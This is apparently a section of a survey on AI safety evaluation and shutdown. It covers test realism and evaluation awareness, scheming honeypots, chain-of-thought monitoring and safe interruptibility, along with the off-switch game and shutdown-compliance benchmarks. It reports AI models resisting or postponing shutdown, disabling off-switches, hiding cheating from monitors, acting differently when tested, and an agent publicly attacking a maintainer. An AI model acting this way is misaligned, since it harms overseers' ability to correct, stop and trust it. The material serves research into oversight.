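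A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, the penalty for inspecting, and how the scenario presented the evidence. The penalty was either a deduction of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or a warning that asking for the evidence could lead to cancellation of the project. Combining these gave 900 scenarios, and each model faced each one five times. The main score was the share of runs in which the model inspected.

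| Runs in which the model inspected | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 96% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| Negligible severity | 85% | 51% | 39% | 15% |
| High severity | near 100% | 98% | near 100% | 89% |
| 10% chance of a problem | near 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% chance of a problem | near 100% | 81% | 74% | 53% |

These figures come from the 300 scenarios that offered the model a named safety report. Severity affected the decision far more than probability did, which is odd given the points at stake. Suppose every problem causes a failure after launch, and a model always halts when it finds one. If the probability of a problem is $p$ and inspecting deducts $c$ points, a model earns $100 - 250p$ points on average by skipping the inspection and $100(1-p) - c$ by inspecting. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile when $c < 150p$. At a 10% chance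 of a problem, the limit is 15 points, which only the two smallest deductions fall within, while at 70% it is 105 points, which covers all four.

A model that simply maximised its points would therefore go from inspecting at half of the numerical costs to inspecting at all of them. The measured rates rose by between 13 and 21 percentage points in the three models that had room to change. The comparison is rough, because a negligible problem might not cause a failure at all. A higher rate is also not always better. Claude Opus 4.8 often inspected when the inspection was not worth its cost by this arithmetic, though a hospital might prefer that mistake to skipping a worthwhile inspection.

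When a finding warranted halting, the models handled it correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. An evaluation that gave them the finding at the start would have made all four look fairly safe. It would not have shown that o3 skipped the inspection about half the time, while Opus almost never did.

### From a test to real use

Nobody deploys a hospital system by choosing between options with points attached, so using a result like this to predict behaviour in real use requires further assumptions. For any tendency test, there are four:

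1. The test scenarios resemble the situations the model will meet, including rare ones in which it could do serious harm.
2. The scoring detects misbehaviour when it happens.
3. The model, tools and instructions in use are the ones that the evaluators tested.
4. The model behaves in the test as it would in the same situation in real use.

If all four hold, the rate of misbehaviour in the test is a fair estimate of the rate in use. Even then, if a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. After 300 runs without misbehaviour, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million similar tasks.

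The choice of scenarios can determine the result of an evaluation. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios, varying whether the model faced a threat and whether it had an opportunity to act badly. Misbehaviour was close to zero when both were absent. When both were present, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs. Each model was vulnerable in a different pattern of situations, so evaluators cannot safely assume that a scenario list that worked well for one model will work for another.

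Evaluators can check their scoring by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether they find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested their audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag the other two. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result covers only overt sabotage.

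The third assumption fails whenever a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools. Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating such updates before launch if they could increase risk. The fourth assumption is the most contested, because models can now often detect when someone is testing them.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. They used a fifth of the data to choose the questions that worked best for each model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

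The AUROC for separating the two kinds of transcript ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

These figures probably overstate what models notice during an ordinary test, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. The figures also rely on the models answering honestly. Some of the signal may be unrelated to testing, because about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model had written them. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

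A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model could therefore be good at recognising tests but rarely change its behaviour in response.

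A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse as a result. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test. Sometimes it acted worse, for example because it concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. Evaluators therefore can't correct for this awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

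### Making tests more realistic

One response is to remove the signs that show a model it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to do this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them safety research that they could sabotage. Another model played the user and simulated the results of any tools the assistants used. To make the setting convincing, the institute copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

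This worked well on ordinary coding tasks. When the researchers showed models one simulated and one real transcript, most did no better than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage tasks, the models could tell simulated transcripts from real ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable, since a model has reason to suspect a test when it gets an unusually high-stakes task. But the model should be just as suspicious if real users give it the same task, so the test would still be representative.

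They also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. They found no sabotage by any of the four models. People reviewed a sample of the runs that an automated grader had flagged, and all of them were false alarms.

Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, tested Gemini models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developers' intentions. They gave the models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code instead of a simulated workplace. In one task, the model reviewed an upgrade to software that monitors models like itself. An aligned model would have no reason to weaken the upgrade, unlike one trying to escape oversight.

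No model schemed unless the prompt encouraged it. The models sometimes schemed when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or urged them to act more independently, so the test could detect scheming. The models seldom suspected they were being tested, and when they did, it was usually because of the added prompts.

The same team's simulated tests seem to have exaggerated the danger because they were artificial. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios. In many of these cases the models were overeager, either playing along with a fictional role or pursuing a goal too hard. In one scenario, a model summarised a budget that recommended replacing it, and removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Across the scenarios, greater realism and fewer nudges tended to bring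 the rate of misbehaviour close to zero.

It is still hard to say how the models would behave if the nudges occurred naturally. A real company might well discuss replacing a model in a document that the model can read. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one of the researchers argued that excessive sensitivity to trigger phrases is itself a form of misalignment, because people will not avoid all of them.

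Another way to make tests realistic is to start from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, judges scored conversations differently depending on which family of models had written the earlier ones.

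With records of real use, evaluators don't have to guess whether a test resembles deployment. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer maintaining a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack to force the volunteer to change their mind. Such a record is strong evidence that the behaviour occurs outside tests, but by then someone has already been harmed. Shevlane and colleagues recommended monitoring models after release and designing new evaluations based on the findings.

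### Reading the model's reasoning

A chain of thought falls between a model's behaviour and its internals. Overseers can read it as ordinary text, without access to activations. The model also draws on it when writing the final answer, because it generates each word from the words before it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes monitoring this text as a complement to interpretability research. Overseers still need the developer to share it. Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not of GPT-5.

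In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied how useful a model's written reasoning is for monitoring and what happens when developers train against it. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions.

They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that training penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved behaviour somewhat. With more, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

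As with training against a probe, a fall in alarms after training can mean either that the model cheats less or that the monitor misses more. Suppose a model cheats on ten tasks in a hundred and the monitor catches nine. After training, the monitor catches one. The model may have almost stopped cheating, or it may still cheat on ten tasks while the monitor misses nine. To tell which, the developer needs a separate check, such as examining whether the code solves the problem. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

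Developers who follow this advice still need to know whether other changes to a model are making its reasoning less useful. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model assigns both scores. Emmons and colleagues checked the method by deliberately degrading some reasoning texts, then found that several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. They meant the scores to be used for tracking models under normal conditions, alongside tests in which a model has a reason to hide something.

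High scores on both measures don't establish that the reasoning is faithful, since a clear and complete argument may not be the one that produced the answer. Tafveez's experiment shows how much a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its decisions, although it used short explanations that the models gave on request rather than their chains of thought. The models nearly always justified their decisions by weighing expected gains and losses, and they often cited the probability of a problem. Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the cost of inspecting reversed the decision in at least 91% of cases for every model. Raising the probability to 70% reversed it in only 9% of cases for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. Changing how the scenario presented the evidence could also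 alter close decisions, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the presentation.

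## Enforcement by interruption: stopping an agent without teaching it the wrong lesson

Fitting a robot with a stop button is easy, but a robot that learns by trial and error also learns from what happens when people press the button.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), a joint paper from Google DeepMind and Oxford, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so carrying averages a reward of only 0.5. It may therefore learn to stay indoors and sort, though its designers still want the boxes carried in. A robot that could reach its own switch might instead learn to disable it. An agent could also learn to seek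 interruptions if they tended to leave it where it could earn more reward.

### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn its task as if the interruptions were no part of it. Their method leaves the agent's observations alone and temporarily replaces its behaviour. An interruption scheme $\langle I, \theta, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}} \rangle$ has three parts:

- $I(h)$, a number from 0 to 1, indicates whether the history $h$ so far calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has pressed the button.
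- $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from a ledge.
- $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys a call to stop at time $t$.

Together they turn the agent's own policy $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

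If the button is down and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and otherwise ignores the button and follows its own policy. A button that always worked could prevent the agent from ever finding out what lies beyond the point where people stop it, so Orseau and Armstrong let $\theta_t$ start below 1 and rise towards 1.

A policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which the agent still learns to act as well as possible in a world without interruptions. To put this in symbols, let the agent learn while people interrupt it. At time $t$, let $V_t^{\pi}$ be the future reward it could expect if it followed its own policy from then on, and let $V_t^{*}$ be the same quantity for the policy that is best without interruptions. The definition requires that, with probability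 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi} \right] = 0.$$

A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Neither version requires the agent to earn as much reward as it can while the interruptions continue. The robot that stays indoors may earn more than one that keeps going out in the rain, but it still fails the definition.

### Why Q-learning ignores a forced action and Sarsa does not

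Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which combines the reward $r$ just received with the value of the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

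$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

In Sarsa's rule, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, whatever the agent does there.

Suppose a robot can enter a corridor or take a detour. The discount factor is 0.9, and entering the corridor earns no immediate reward. Once the robot is in the corridor, continuing is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. An operator forces it to stand still on half of its visits. Q-learning's target for entering the corridor is always $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Sarsa's target is 9 when the operator doesn't intervene and 0 when the operator does, so it averages 4.5. If the detour is worth 6, the Q-learning robot still enters the corridor, while the Sarsa robot learns to avoid it.

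Sarsa's estimate is more accurate than Q-learning's while the operator keeps intervening, since entering the corridor then brings only 4.5 on average. Q-learning also records that standing still is worth 0, but the maximum in its update rule keeps that 0 from lowering the value of entering the corridor.

A small change fixes Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa draws $a'$ in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced. In the corridor, the robot would continue under its own policy, so the target returns to 9, apart from the effect of occasional random exploration.

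Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weaker version of the definition. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from all the others, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this exploration, one of their schedules sets the chance of ignoring an interruption at $c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is at most 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent would ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c'$ makes interruptions more reliable but slows exploration. This schedule is awkward for an emergency stop because the agent ignores interruptions most often early on, when it is inexperienced and people are most likely to need to stop it.

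*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) notes this dependence on a slow schedule and instead proposes switching the agent to a simulated world when someone presses the button. There the agent seems to carry on acting and collecting reward, so if the simulation is good enough, it has no lost reward to learn from.

### The off-switch gridworld

The off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests agents on the corridor problem. An interruption stops the agent on half of its trips unless it first detours to a button that disables the interruption. The setting is a warehouse, where operators often need to turn the agent off so that it doesn't collide with workers.

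Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow is a neural-network descendant of Q-learning. A2C is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. As the theory predicted, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not.

Rainbow's result depended on the program recording the action that took place, not the one Rainbow had proposed, when the environment overrode its move. In the corridor example, if Q-learning recorded each forced stop as "continue", its estimate for continuing would fall to 5, the average of 10 and 0, and its target for entering the corridor would be 4.5, the same as Sarsa's. An algorithm proven to be safely interruptible can therefore lose that property if its code records the wrong action.

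Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or can learn about a better one (off-policy, like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not the deciding factor, because the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. They trained four algorithms on the off-switch environment and on a smaller version of another gridworld from the same suite, in which drinking whisky brings a small immediate reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

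| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (keep whichever policies earn most) | Yes | No |

None of the four algorithms behaved well in both environments. An algorithm that ignores forced actions also ignores the random moves that follow the whisky. Designers can get both right only if they decide in advance which disturbances to treat as interruptions and which to treat as part of the environment.

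Langlois and Everitt also built an environment with a flawed reward function, in which a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent act. If the agent exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning arguably preferable, despite its lower reward, because it left the flaw visible.

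Human feedback can also discourage an agent from pressing the button. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in a similar gridworld on a supervisor's choices between clips of behaviour. In 100 repeated trials, the agent's preferred route after 50 queries never included the button. The paper's explanation is that a supervisor would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. That holds only if the supervisor can recognise avoidance, which is easier when the agent presses a purple button on a small grid than when it subtly changes its route.

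### Several agents learning at once

Interrupting one agent can teach another the wrong lesson. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for speed and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, because keeping Adam from braking gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. If the road later turns snowy, Adam can't safely slow down. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent Bob's car from learning to tailgate.

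The single-agent definition also breaks down here, because it compares the learner with an optimal policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and they may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead set two conditions on the learning process. The agents must keep exploring everything even as $\theta_t$ rises to 1. And once the current state, action and Q-values are known, the next update must not depend on how often interruptions occur:

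$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Q-learning satisfies the second condition if every agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. A forced action by one agent then just produces another combination. The table of values becomes very large, so in practice each agent often records only its own actions, and the condition fails.

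Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random in 10% of rounds, so it plays 0 in 5% of rounds. If an operator forces B to play 1 in 90% of rounds, B plays 0 in only 0.5%. A can't see the operator, and choosing 0 now earns it a point a tenth as often.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal after each step in which any agent was interrupted, so that they all discard that step. Discarding data can introduce its own bias. For instance, if interruptions happened only when an agent arrived in a particular state, deleting those steps would make the state look unreachable. The method avoids this bias in their model because, given the state and every agent's action, an interruption does not depend on how the step turns out. Their proofs cover agents with lookup tables, and they left neural networks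 for later work.

### Agents that know about the switch

These results concern how a learning rule uses its data. The Q-learning robot enters the corridor because no entry in its table represents the operator's habits. A robot that plans with a model of the world might represent those habits well. If the model includes the operator and the relay that cuts the motors, the robot can calculate that the corridor is worth 4.5 and take the detour before anyone has stopped it.

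Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to one idealised planner, which needs more computation than any real computer could provide. It learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and it meets the weaker version of the definition. They offered it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that intelligence alone doesn't create the resistance, but the agent plans as though it will always carry out its chosen policy, so the proof doesn't cover a planner that predicts its own interruptions.

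Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats the concept as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Interruptibility in this sense only rules out *learning* to avoid interruptions, so it doesn't help if an agent already has a reason to resist the first interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had chosen a correct reward function. This is reasonable in the warehouse, because the robot does nothing wrong by going out in the rain. But people often stop a machine because it is doing something harmful that its reward function fails to penalise. A safely interruptible agent will go back to the same behaviour once the interruption ends, so interrupting it limits the damage, but someone still has to correct the reward function.

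### Whether stopping is itself safe

The definition has to hold for every interruption policy, including a dangerous one. A car that freezes in the fast lane whenever someone presses the button could satisfy it. The EU's AI Act is stricter, requiring that a stop button bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state, and that even stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people on it.

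Orseau and Armstrong recognised part of this problem. A robot that shuts down every night at 2 a.m. should put down whatever it is carrying first. To do so, it has to anticipate the shutdown, but their method keeps interruptions out of the robot's estimates. They thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

Returning control to an agent after an interruption has its own risks. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone that relied on a running memory of nearby traffic. The drone flew each scenario twice, once with a supervisor temporarily taking over and once without. In 15% of these pairs, it crashed some time after regaining control but did not crash in the uninterrupted flight. Wiping its memory at the handover made matters worse. Designs that gave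 the drone a signal when someone else was steering cut the 15% figure to between 4% and 6%. The length of each takeover mattered more than the total time. One takeover of 20 steps turned a success into a failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four takeovers of five steps.

Language models can also do worse after an interruption. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models from five families while they were reasoning, either by limiting their time or by changing the information they had. Models that did well under ordinary conditions did not necessarily do well when interrupted.

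### How far this applies to language-model agents

The theorems do not cover language-model agents. Developers usually train these agents with policy-gradient methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Conrad and colleagues trained their drone with such a method and excluded the interrupted steps from the policy's update, because the drone had not chosen those actions. This prevents the drone from getting credit or blame for the supervisor's steering, but it would not solve the corridor problem, because entering the corridor is the robot's own choice and would still bring only 4.5 on average.

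In the 2016 scheme, an interruption takes over the agent's actions, whereas a language-model agent often receives a message asking it to stop and then decides what to do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to such requests by inserting them into recordings of programming tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. A smaller set of tests omitted the signature check. A third set hid a stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where the right response was to keep working. The table shows the results on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

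| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

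When models can't check the source of a stop instruction, those that stop readily for an operator also tend to stop for anyone who can plant a message. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is asking. But some models carried on after confirming the signature, so caution can't explain all of it. In one case, Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown it had verified, on the grounds that its fix was finished but not yet submitted. These tests measure whether a model complies, and can't show whether earlier interruptions taught it not to comply.

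*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. It distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be catastrophic. Resistance during unfinished programming tasks is evidence mainly for the weaker claim.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. It recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model complying. The 2016 question of whether an agent learns to avoid interruption still arises if developers later train the model on the runs that people stopped. If every stopped run counts as a failure,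 training rewards the model for avoiding whatever leads people to stop it. The model might then behave better or merely hide the behaviour that gets it stopped, as with training against a monitor.

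## Enforcement by off-switch: when a system has reason to allow shutdown

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning to avoid its stop button, but an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid the button before anyone has pressed it. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, and there is a 30% chance that its operator will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 7 points. If it can disable the switch for a 1-point penalty, its expected reward is 9. A robot that maximises its reward will disable the switch. The reward has nothing to do with survival, but the robot has to stay on to deliver the parcel, as it would for most other tasks.

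Whether a trained agent would have this incentive depends on the goals it acquires. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, because most possible reward functions favour some outcome that shutdown would rule out. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what is true of most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

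Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a related argument in 2023 about situations that an agent never encountered in training. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. For any such function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping two of its rewards produces an equally likely one that favours continuing, provided the agent cares enough about future reward. Fewer functions favour shutdown when there are more ways to continue. David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption because trained agents generalise. A model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another kind just because that kind was absent from its training.

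### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a robot a reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, the robot's goal is to serve a human's interests, but it doesn't know exactly what those are. It is considering an action $a$ whose value to the human, $U_a$, may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

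- It can act at once without consulting the human, which is worth $U_a$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing its plan and waiting. The human then either permits the action, which is worth $U_a$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human permits the action when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between the value of deferring and the value of its next best option:

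$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0) \geq 0.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot's incentive to defer to a human who can switch it off is never negative when the human is rational. If the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting without deferring or switching itself off.

For example, suppose the robot believes that $U_a$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human stops the action in the 40% of cases where it would do harm. In the other 60%, the action goes ahead and is worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, so the incentive to defer is $18 - 10 = 8$.

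The robot gains from deferring because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If a random power cut stopped the robot 30% of the time instead, waiting to see whether it happened would be worth only 7, and the robot would do better to act at once.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's goal is the human's utility, which it is uncertain about, and its beliefs match the real odds.
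- The human knows whether the action is good and decides accordingly.
- Waiting costs nothing, and the robot does exactly what it announced.
- The game happens once, and the human's decision is the only further information the robot can get about its objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

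*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and finds that a robot may then avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a robot has tested a software update and found it safe, but can't show the result to its owner, who would sensibly refuse the update without it. The robot serves the owner better by installing the update without asking. Giving either side more information can make the robot defer more often or less often, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

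### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The human permits a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$. In the example, deferring is then worth

$$18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e.$$

When the error rate $e$ exceeds 8/26, or about 31%, the value of asking falls below 10, the value of acting, so the robot prefers to act without asking. With a narrower range of beliefs, the robot tolerates fewer mistakes, even if the average value of the action stays the same.

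| Robot's belief about the action's value | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot acts if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | $18 - 26e$ | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 30 | 10 | $11.25 - 12.5e$ | 10% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | $10 - 10e$ | 0% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value defers only to a human who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off-switch when the human is not fully rational.

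Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In their model, the human permits the action with probability

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 10$ and the robot's original belief, the human errs about 14% of the time, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If the human made the same share of mistakes regardless of the stakes, it would be worth only 14.4.

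For a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derived a general formula for the incentive to defer:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and $\pi'$ measures how quickly the chance of permission rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions respond to the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

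Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off-switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But the same calculation can go wrong if the robot underestimates a competent adult. If the adult actually errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 16.7 in the example. A robot that puts the error rate at 35% values deferring at 8.9 and acts instead.

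Designers can't solve this just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is more likely to defer but less useful, because it is worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Obedience and mistaken models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied whether a robot should always obey people if it can sometimes serve them better by overruling them. Their robot receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. They proved that, with a correct model of the human, this robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the human sometimes errs. The advantage comes entirely from disobeying some orders, and in the long run the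 robot follows only the orders that really are best.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only speed and fuel, and its owner orders a slower route that uses more fuel but avoids a school. No way of weighing speed against fuel makes that route best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed.

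Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys unconditionally for an initial period (ten orders in their test) and checks whether each order, taken alone, fits its model. If many orders do not fit, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the value that robots with missing features had lost.

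In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot may have no incentive to obey shutdown commands when its programming is wrong, which is when people most need a working switch.

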